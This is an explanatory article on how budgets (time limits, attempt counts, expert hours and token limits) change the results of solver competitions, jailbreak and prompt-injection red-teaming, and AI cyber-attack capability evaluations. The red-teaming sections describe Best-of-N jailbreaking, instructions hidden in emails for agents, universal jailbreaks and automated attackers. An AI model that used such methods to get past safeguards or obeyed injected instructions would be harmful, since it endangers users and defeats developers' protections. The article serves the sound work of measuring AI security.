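Suppose the time limit is 5,000 seconds, solver A solves 8 of 10 problems in 100 seconds each, and solver B solves 9 of them in 2,000 seconds each. A's PAR-2 score is (8 × 100 + 2 × 10,000) / 10 = 2,080 seconds. B's is (9 × 2,000 + 1 × 10,000) / 10 = 2,800 seconds, so A wins although it solved fewer problems. If the penalty is ten times the limit instead of twice, A's score becomes 10,080 and B's becomes 6,800, so B wins. Neither average estimates the true mean time, because the runs on unsolved problems are censored.

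SMT-COMP has a 24-second ranking because some users want quick answers. A programmer who waits for a solver many times a day may prefer one that solves most problems in seconds to one that solves a few more in 20 minutes.

### Reading the results at a different limit

Competitions often publish a *cactus plot*, a chart of how many problems each solver settled within a given time per problem. To draw one, the organisers sort each solver's successful runs from fastest to slowest and plot the running count against time. Readers can then see what each solver would have scored under any shorter time limit, and two solvers swap rank where their curves cross.

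Ladner and colleagues' published run times contain such crossings. The table shows how many of the first 45 ACAS Xu problems each of five tools had settled at four points in time. The property holds in all 45.

| Verifier | 5 s | 25 s | 60 s | 116 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 30 | 43 | 44 | 45 |
| nnenum | 22 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| Bright | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

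With a 5-second limit, ACT leads, and Bright and NeuralSAT solve nothing because neither ever finished in less than 11 seconds. With a 25-second limit, Bright leads and NeuralSAT also passes ACT. At the official limit, all five solvers tie. If the proposer had chosen 5 or 25 seconds instead, the same runs would have produced a winner, and a different one at each limit.

SobolBox took between 64 and 70 seconds on every problem, so it would have settled none of them under a one-minute limit. It tests sample inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "proved" answers as high-confidence but unsound, so they are not proofs in the usual sense. The competition still counts them as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample.

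Reading a cactus plot at a shorter time limit may understate what a tool could solve under that limit. VNN-COMP passes the time limit to each tool at the start of a run, and some tools adjust their strategy to it. In 2021, for example, α,β-CROWN used a slow but precise method on as many neurons as the time allowed, then switched to a faster one for the rest. With a shorter limit, it would have switched earlier. A tool may therefore have solved less after 25 seconds of a run with a 116-second limit than it would have with a 25-second limit.

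The plot also gives no information about times beyond the limit, even if the curve is nearly flat at the end.

### Why waiting twice as long may not help

For many solvers, a run that has lasted five minutes may still be far from finished. In the late 1990s, the computer scientists Carla Gomes and Bart Selman and their colleagues studied solvers that make some choices at random and go back when a choice leads nowhere. They ran such a solver many times on the same problem, changing only the random choices. Some runs finished almost at once, while others took thousands of times longer. An unlucky early choice can trap a solver in a huge region of the search that contains nothing useful.

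They found that the run times often had a *heavy tail*, which means that the share of very long runs shrinks slowly. A simple model of this is

P(*T* > *t*) = (*t*<sub>0</sub> / *t*)<sup>*α*</sup> for *t* ≥ *t*<sub>0</sub>

where *T* is the run time, *t*<sub>0</sub> is the shortest possible run time, and a smaller *α* means a heavier tail. If *α* is 1 or less, the average run time in this model is infinite. Real searches over a finite number of cases do end, so the model describes only the times that anyone can observe.

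Take *t*<sub>0</sub> = 1 second and *α* = 0.5. After 100 seconds, 10% of runs are still going. After 400 seconds it is 5%, and after 10,000 seconds it is 1%. For a run that is unfinished at time *t*, the chance that it is still unfinished at 2*t* is

P(*T* > 2*t* | *T* > *t*) = 2<sup>−*α*</sup> ≈ 0.71

So doubling the time gives an unfinished run only a 29% chance of finishing, however long it has already lasted. An extra 100 seconds is enough for 29% of the runs still running at 100 seconds, but only about 5% of those still running at 1,000 seconds and 0.5% at 10,000 seconds.

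In a process without a heavy tail, by contrast, a run might have the same chance of finishing in every second and take 100 seconds on average. An unfinished run then has a 63% chance of finishing in the next 100 seconds, no matter how long it has lasted. Someone who knows only that a run is unfinished at 300 seconds cannot tell which of the two patterns applies, and so cannot say much about whether it will finish by 600 seconds.

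Gomes, Selman and their colleagues also showed that a solver can often escape a heavy tail by restarting with new random choices. In the example, a single run of 100 seconds fails 10% of the time. A run of 10 seconds fails about 32% of the time, but ten independent runs of 10 seconds all fail only about once in 100,000 tries. Both approaches use 100 seconds in total, so a report that gives only the total time omits the most important detail, how the solver divided that time.

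This result is about repeated runs on one problem. VNN-COMP publishes only one running time for each tool on each problem, so its data cannot show whether neural network verifiers have heavy-tailed running times of this kind.

### Faster computers or better solvers?

When a competition's tools solve more problems than the year before, part of the gain may come from better hardware. In the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, the teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory. In 2021 the organisers moved everything to rented computers of equal cost. The tools had become much faster, but Bak and colleagues say it was unclear how much of this came from better algorithms and how much from better hardware.

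Standard machines have not removed the problem, because teams can switch between them. The reports list the verifier PyRAT on a computer without a graphics chip in 2025 and on one with a graphics chip in 2026. On a benchmark of networks used inside computer systems, it settled 40 problems in 2025 and 163 out of 194 in 2026. Its developers had also changed the software, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the hardware.

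A fixed set of problems can also become too easy to measure progress. The organisers kept one benchmark from 2020 in the next two competitions, unscored, to track how the tools improved. By 2022 the tools had solved nearly all of it, so Brix and colleagues judged it a poor measure of further improvement.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran SAT solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019 to separate the effects of better algorithms and better hardware. They concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. No exact split exists, however, because each one's share depends on which is changed first. Going from Grasp, a 1996 solver, on the old machine to the modern CaDiCaL on the new one adds 117 solved problems. Hardware accounts for 3 of these if the machine is changed first and 92 if the solver is changed first, and the algorithm accounts for the rest. Most of the gain comes from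 having both, because the modern solver can use the extra speed and memory and Grasp mostly can't.

A time limit in a safety claim therefore goes out of date as both hardware and solvers improve. A result of "no counterexample in an hour" from a few years ago may be weak today, even on the same computer, because a newer solver could do far more in that hour.

### Proofs that another program can check

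Without a proof, users have to trust a large and complicated program when a solver answers "no solution exists". The SAT Competition therefore requires a proof of this answer in its main track. The solver records each new fact as it derives it, and a separate, much simpler program checks that every step follows from the earlier ones.

Here is a very small example. Suppose a formula contains four conditions on two statements, *a* and *b*:

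1. *a* or *b* is true.
2. *a* is true or *b* is false.
3. *a* is false or *b* is true.
4. *a* is false or *b* is false.

If *a* were false, condition 1 would make *b* true and condition 2 would make *b* false, so *a* must be true. But then condition 3 makes *b* true and condition 4 makes *b* false, so no solution exists. Anyone can check this argument without knowing how the solver found it or how long it took. If the formula describes a violation, the proof shows that no such violation exists, not just that the solver failed to find one. The proof covers only the formula, so someone still has to check that the formula describes the right violation.

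Real proofs can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to find out whether one can colour every whole number from 1 to *n* red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². For *n* = 7,824 they found a colouring that works, a witness that a reader can check quickly. For *n* = 7,825 no colouring works, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes.

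Checking therefore needs its own time limit. The SAT Competition has typically allowed the checker 40,000 seconds, eight times as long as the solver. If the checker does not finish, the problem counts as unsolved, even if the solver finished and its proof was correct. SV-COMP also asks for evidence that other tools can check, and usually allows 15 minutes to confirm a proof but only 90 seconds to confirm an error.

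VNN-COMP still accepts an answer of "proved" without a proof. Its organisers use other safeguards, including a benchmark of 100 problems whose answers they already know. SuperSimple gave its 14 wrong answers on that benchmark. The organisers also include problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, which in 2026 exposed eight wrong answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN, the overall winner.

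Checkable proofs would also make it matter less who wrote a verifier. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The competition found no wrong answers among its results, but 1,947 of them were claims that a property holds, and nobody has proofs of those claims to check. The 2025 and 2026 reports both list requiring such proofs as a long-term goal.

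## How does the number of attempts change a red-teaming result?

Red teaming produces no checkable proof, so the strength of a null result depends on how many attacks the team tried and how good they were. In an early example, running the same kind of attack for longer on image classifiers overturned a published result.

### From 20 steps to 1,000

In 2018 Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed *adversarial logit pairing*, which trains a classifier to give similar outputs for an ordinary image and for an altered version meant to fool it. They tested this defence with an attack that alters an image in small steps, each pushing the classifier towards a wrong label chosen by the attacker. In total, the attack could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They reported that the classifier still labelled 27.9% of the images correctly, compared with 1.5%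 for an earlier defence.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, first used the inventors' test code and found that accuracy fell significantly when they raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 100. They then wrote their own version of the standard attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. The classifier labelled only 0.6% of the images correctly, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time.

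The extra steps may not explain the whole drop from 27.9% to 0.6%. The inventors accepted the new result but said their own figure came from different, unreleased models. Even so, Engstrom and colleagues found that the defence slowed the attack without making the classifier more robust. The attack needed more steps than against an ordinary classifier, but it still succeeded, and at the full size of change both classifiers had an accuracy of roughly zero.

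### Attack success rate at *k*

A thousand steps on one image are one long attempt, because each step continues from the last. Red teams that test chatbots and AI agents usually make many separate attempts on each target, such as a forbidden request. They report the *attack success rate at k*, the share of targets on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

Suppose each attempt on a target succeeds with the same chance *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with chance 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with chance (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

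ASR@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each independent attempt has a success probability *p* of 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 50% after 693, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. A red team that stops after 100 attempts will find nothing nine times out of ten, although an attacker with a few thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed.

The formula assumes attempts are independent. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, sending that prompt 100 times amounts to one attempt. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts. An attacker can't reach a high *k* if the provider closes their account after the third try.

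Testers can use one set of *n* attempts on a target to estimate the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, for any *k* up to *n*. If *c* of the *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success, which is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, the estimate for 10 attempts is 9.8%. Those 200 attempts give no direct estimate for 1,000 attempts.

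### When some targets are harder than others

A model may refuse one target request almost every time and another only half the time, so the average success rate per attempt is not enough to predict the success rate after many attempts. The table compares three hypothetical sets of targets, all with an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

| Attempts per target | Every target has a 1% chance | Chances follow a beta distribution | One target in 100 always falls, the rest never do |
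|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78.3% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 93.0% | 1% |

The *beta distribution* in the middle column is a common way to describe how a probability varies. Its density is proportional to *p*<sup>*α*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*β*−1</sup>. When *α* is below 1, many targets have chances close to zero. The example uses *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 49.5.

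To find the share of targets that survive *k* attempts, we average (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> simply replaces *β* with *β* + *k*, so the integral has an exact answer:

*S*(*k*) = Γ(*α* + *β*) Γ(*β* + *k*) / [Γ(*β*) Γ(*α* + *β* + *k*)] ≈ [Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] × *k*<sup>−*α*</sup> for large *k*

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The surviving share falls as a power of *k*, much more slowly than the exponential fall for a single target. With *α* = 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut the surviving share by a factor of only about 3.2 when *k* is large. In the table, it falls from 21.7% at 1,000 attempts to 7.0% at 10,000.

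Making *k* attempts defeats most targets whose chance of being defeated on a single attempt is well above 1/*k*, and few of those whose chance is well below it. The survivors are roughly the targets with a chance below 1/*k*. If these chances follow a beta distribution, the share of targets that survive shrinks in proportion to (1/*k*)<sup>*α*</sup>.

### The power laws of 2024 and what came after

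Two studies in 2024 measured curves of this shape. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues let language models try mathematics and programming problems many times. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* sent models random variations of each harmful request until the model answered. With up to 10,000 variations per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% of those to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In both studies, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as *ak*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants. Near 100% success, that quantity is almost equal to the surviving share.

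Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They reexamined the data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests and confirmed that the failure rate on each one falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The power law appears only in the average, because a few targets with tiny chances of success take very many attempts. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* appears exactly when the density of *p*, the chance of success on a single attempt, behaves like *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup> near zero. This explains an exception in the 2024 data. The attack on Meta's Llama 3 8B eventually succeeded on every request, so there was no group of near-impossible targets, and the share of requests on which it had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law.

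Researchers have since disagreed about the exact curve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes a beta distribution and uses it to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law and models how the chance of success varies between requests with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the chance follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with extremely small chances than a beta distribution does, so the number of requests that survive all *k* attempts eventually falls faster than any power of *k*. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* had already noted a slight bend in that direction for GPT-4o.

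Halder and colleagues reported in 2026 that the power law turns into an exponential at very large *k*. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited size of the test sets. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once an attacker has made many more attempts than that request needs on average, the number of requests that have not yet succeeded falls exponentially. A longer list would probably contain harder requests and delay the change.

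These disagreements matter to anyone predicting results beyond the number of attempts made. A request that has failed 100 times might have a success chance of 1 in 500 per attempt, or 1 in a million. Over 10,000 attempts, the first would almost certainly succeed at least once, while the second would have only a 1% chance of doing so. Because 100 straight failures are likely in both cases, the prediction depends on the assumed distribution of success chances.

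Grading mistakes also distort the result more as the number of attempts grows. If an automatic grader wrongly marks one refusal in 10,000 as a success, 63% of targets that always refuse will appear broken after 10,000 attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* lists reducing these errors as one way to get a more accurate curve.

### What system cards report

Some developers now publish success rates at several values of *k* in their *system cards*, the safety documents that accompany new models. Most of these figures concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent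 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. The measured rate is much lower, as one would expect if some targets are far harder to attack than others.

Anthropic's newer system cards use a different benchmark, which Gray Swan built from attacks in the public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic published these results for three of its models, this time at 1, 10 and 15 attempts:

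| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The most robust model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

These rates also depend on the list of attacks. TechFeed gives an earlier rate for Opus 5 of 2.0% at 15 attempts, from a version of the benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The September version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the model's rate is 4.8%, also at 15 attempts. The new attacks and scenarios probably explain most of the difference, although the test settings may have changed too.

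A fixed list of attacks can't include ones nobody has invented yet, so Gray Swan also trains AI attackers that improve through practice. In September it tested the Claude models on 40 coding scenarios with an earlier attacker and a stronger one that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. Each attacker got 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows the results without Anthropic's extra filters against prompt injection.

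| Model | Earlier attacker: successful attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

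With the number of attempts fixed at 200, better training of the attacker raised its success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%. Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one. The number of attempts therefore doesn't measure the attacker's full budget, which includes training. Anthropic considers the test much more permissive than real conditions because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test. In the Fable 5.1 test, every successful attack reached Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a filter flags a request.

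The share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios broken can give very different impressions. The earlier attacker succeeded in only 0.3% of attempts against Sonnet 5 but broke 7 of the 40 scenarios, or 17.5%. In the stronger test, Anthropic's extra filters cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. That reduction is much more valuable if a failed attempt alerts someone than if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

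Other developers often publish only an average success rate per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on every target had that chance of success, about 98% of targets would be compromised within 100 attempts. If attacks always worked on a few targets and never on the others, the share compromised would stay at 3.77%. To know which case is closer to the truth, readers need either the success rate at a higher *k* or the spread between targets.

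Many failed attempts may still be weak evidence that a system would withstand a better attacker. In one public challenge, 6,000 prompt-injection attempts failed. The programmer Willison (2026) still advised against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might get through.

### Hours of expert work

Counting attempts makes less sense when the attackers are people, because an expert may spend an hour preparing one prompt. The AI Security Institute instead measures how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests.

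Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in an early UK AISI test, four language models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attack patterns five times. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two later systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse, including weapons. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes of expert time, while the second took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

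The 10-minute figure leaves out the time someone else spent discovering the publicly known weakness that the expert used. For the second system, the experts had to develop a new method. Each figure also comes from a single success, and luck greatly affects how long a search takes. Even if both systems needed the same time on average, and success were equally likely in every minute of work, one search would take at least 40 times as long as the other in about 1 in 20 comparisons.

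Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, put the time needed to break safeguards at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found models with downloadable weights 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Strong safeguards may have spread beyond biology, but one test of one system can't establish a trend.

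The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. A pass/fail result would therefore be the same for the system that took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the one that took 7 hours.

### A bounty that nobody won

Far more human hours went into testing Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, filters that screen what users ask a model and what it answers. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues described the first test in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

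In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week, with eight levels to pass. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four passed every level, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Chance alone could explain the difference, so these results don't show that the first version was safe and the second was not. If both versions had allowed one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours of work on average, a 3,000-hour test would still have found none about 44% of the time.

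The two tests also differed in the version tested and the people testing it. The first version refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical, and the changes that fixed this may have made the second version easier to break. The second test, the public challenge, had more participants than the bounty, but they spent less time each, averaging about 11 hours compared with about 16. A larger group probably brings more distinct ideas, which may help a red team much as restarts help a solver.

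Any count of hours also needs a clear rule for what counts as a success and ends the count. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. The time to first success was very short if the hacker was right, and still unknown if Anthropic was.

### Is a slower failure a safety gain?

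Developers can reasonably argue that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Safes, for example, are rated by how many minutes they withstand an attack with tools. A system that takes 7 hours to break will stop many people who would have broken one that takes 10 minutes, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. UK AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems give society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

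Whether a rise in the effort needed for an attack counts as a security gain depends on how hard that effort is for the attacker to supply. Raising the number of attack steps against adversarial logit pairing from 20 to 1,000 multiplied the work by 50, slightly more than the 40-fold rise in expert hours. But that attack was already automatic, so the extra steps took only more computing time, while the extra hours required scarce skill. Expert hours can also become less of a barrier if the work is automated. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

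Hours to first success are a better measure than pass or fail when every system eventually fails, when real attackers need about as much effort as the testers, and when the developer has time to notice an attack and respond. They are a poor measure once a working method becomes public. The first attacker may need 7 hours to find the method, but until the developer blocks it, others can copy it in minutes, so the time it takes to repeat an attack matters as much as the time it takes to find it. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

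A pass-or-fail test remains the right one when a single successful attack would be intolerable and the likely attacker can keep trying for almost any number of hours. The difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours would hardly matter to a well-funded government team.

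## How do dangerous-capability scores change with the budget?

A larger budget mostly allows more attempts in red-teaming, and longer attempts in tests of whether an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack. The agent has to explore a system, try something, work out why it failed and try again, and it can run out of tokens at any step.

Evaluators limit turns, tokens, time or spending to keep their tests affordable and comparable. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, these limits rarely changed the results until recently, because many models got stuck early. They lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost.

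### Raising the limit to 50 million tokens

AISI published that study in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow.

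A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. A long attempt soon exceeds this limit, and a larger token budget is then of little use unless the agent can free up space. AISI therefore gave the models a tool for *context compaction*, which shortens the record of earlier work. In the later tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the model replaced its earlier turns with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens.

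A budget of 50 million tokens is also smaller than it sounds, because it includes the tokens the model reads, and an agent usually rereads its record at every turn. If the record is 100,000 tokens long, the budget lasts about 500 turns.

In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The larger budgets helped older models too, but less than they helped newer ones.

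A rise of this kind can change the conclusion of a safety assessment. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the rise between those points is steady on a logarithmic scale, the success rate in per cent at a budget of *B* tokens is

*S*(*B*) = 5 + 5.4 × log<sub>2</sub>(*B* / 2,000,000)

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 20% or more. This model scores about 17.5% with a budget of 10 million tokens, so the developer doesn't have to add them, but it scores about 23% with 20 million, so the developer does. If the score kept rising along the same line, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens. The line must flatten at some point because scores can't exceed 100%, but the rising part doesn't show where.

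AISI and Irregular ran enough attempts to show that scores rise with the budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. They also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. Old and new models used the same type of scaffold, so the difference between them probably comes from the models.

### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues followed this up with data on 71 *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, made five attempts at each task with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models' scores were still rising at the limit.

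The researchers split the progress between model generations into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. *Reliability* is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and *efficiency* is how few tokens it needs for them. Newer models did better on all three.

Newer models are more efficient, so they often need smaller budgets for tasks that older models could already solve. But they can also solve harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens, and a small budget hides this ability. Progress is also uneven, since AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

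The test software reported whether the model had completed the task, so the model could keep trying after a wrong answer. This is fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can find out whether a stolen password works by trying it. The results may not apply to tasks where the agent isn't told when it has failed.

### A network attack in 32 steps

Capture-the-flag tasks are self-contained and test particular skills. AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps. In one range, The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to a corporate network and has 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

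McFadyen and colleagues analysed attempts on this range by five models, with five attempts each and a limit of 100 million tokens. Three were still completing more steps when they reached the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, levelled off early, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it. The newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps on average.

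No tested model completed this attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, but some did with larger budgets. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Both models can therefore complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to show which is better. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

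An evaluator with a limit of 10 million tokens would have recorded no completed attack by any of these models. A score based on the number of steps completed would have been more informative, because it shows how far each agent got before the tokens ran out.

More attempts cannot make up for a limit that is too low for each attempt. Suppose an agent needs at least 30 million tokens to finish. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each will all fail, while a single attempt of 100 million, the same total, may succeed. Restarts helped the randomised solvers described earlier, but in a network attack each step builds on the previous ones, so a restart loses the passwords and access the agent has already gained.

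The networks in these ranges are small and have no active defenders, so a model that completes The Last Ones has not shown that it could break into a well-protected company. The missing defenders make the model look more dangerous than it may be, and a small token budget makes it look less dangerous than it may be, but nobody has measured how the two errors compare.

### How a time horizon works

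Evaluators often summarise such results as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task that an agent can complete at a given success rate. The length is the time that a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, the nonprofit that introduced the measure, calculates it:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates instead.
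2. The agent makes six attempts at each task, up to a limit on tokens and time.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

An agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

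The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time *t*, which we can write as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 16 hours and *b* = 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours.

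Now suppose this agent needs 2 million tokens for every hour a task would take a person. The table shows its chance of success under three token limits.

| Human time | Tokens needed | Limit of 2.5 million | Limit of 10 million | Limit of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 million | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 4 million | 0% | 89% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 8 million | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 16 million | 0% | 0% | 67% |
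| 16 hours | 32 million | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The agent is the same in every column, but the longest task it completes at least half the time is 1.25 hours with the smallest limit, 5 hours with the middle one and 16 hours with the largest. Real attempts at the same task use different numbers of tokens, so success falls more gradually than it does here, though it still drops most on the longest tasks.

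### Do longer tasks really need more tokens?

AISI tested this assumption on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it with the time the task takes a person. The number of tokens rose with human time as a power law, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long would therefore need about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

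The exponent is only a rough guide. AISI also says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task and millions on a one-hour task, which implies a steeper rise than an exponent of 1. The comparison covers only tasks that some agent solved, so it leaves out any that would have needed more tokens than the agents had.

Individual tasks can be far from the trend. Six of AISI's narrow cyber tasks would take an expert more than eight hours, the longest of them 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, less than twice as long as the longest of the six, but no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who chose a budget for a new task from its human time alone could be wrong by a factor of ten.

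A recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. The work would have taken a human engineer weeks.

### Two hours or fourteen?

AISI normally measures cyber time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and reports the limit with the result. For example, AISI estimated that with this budget Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

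AISI chose the low limit so that it could compare models over time, and it acknowledged that the limit understates what the models can do. Without the low limit, the best models solved so many of the tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon for them.

In July 2026 AISI published estimates of the 80% horizon at several budgets. For the best models, it was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one other recent model, it rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours over the same range. Increasing the budget twentyfold therefore made the horizon six or seven times as long.

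The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, horizons that double every 4.7 months become about 6 times as long in a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months and become about 17 times as long.

Testing every model with the same small budget understates newer models more than older ones, and so understates the improvement between them. An older model's score drops little because it could not have solved the long tasks even with a larger budget, but the score of a newer model that could have solved them drops much more.

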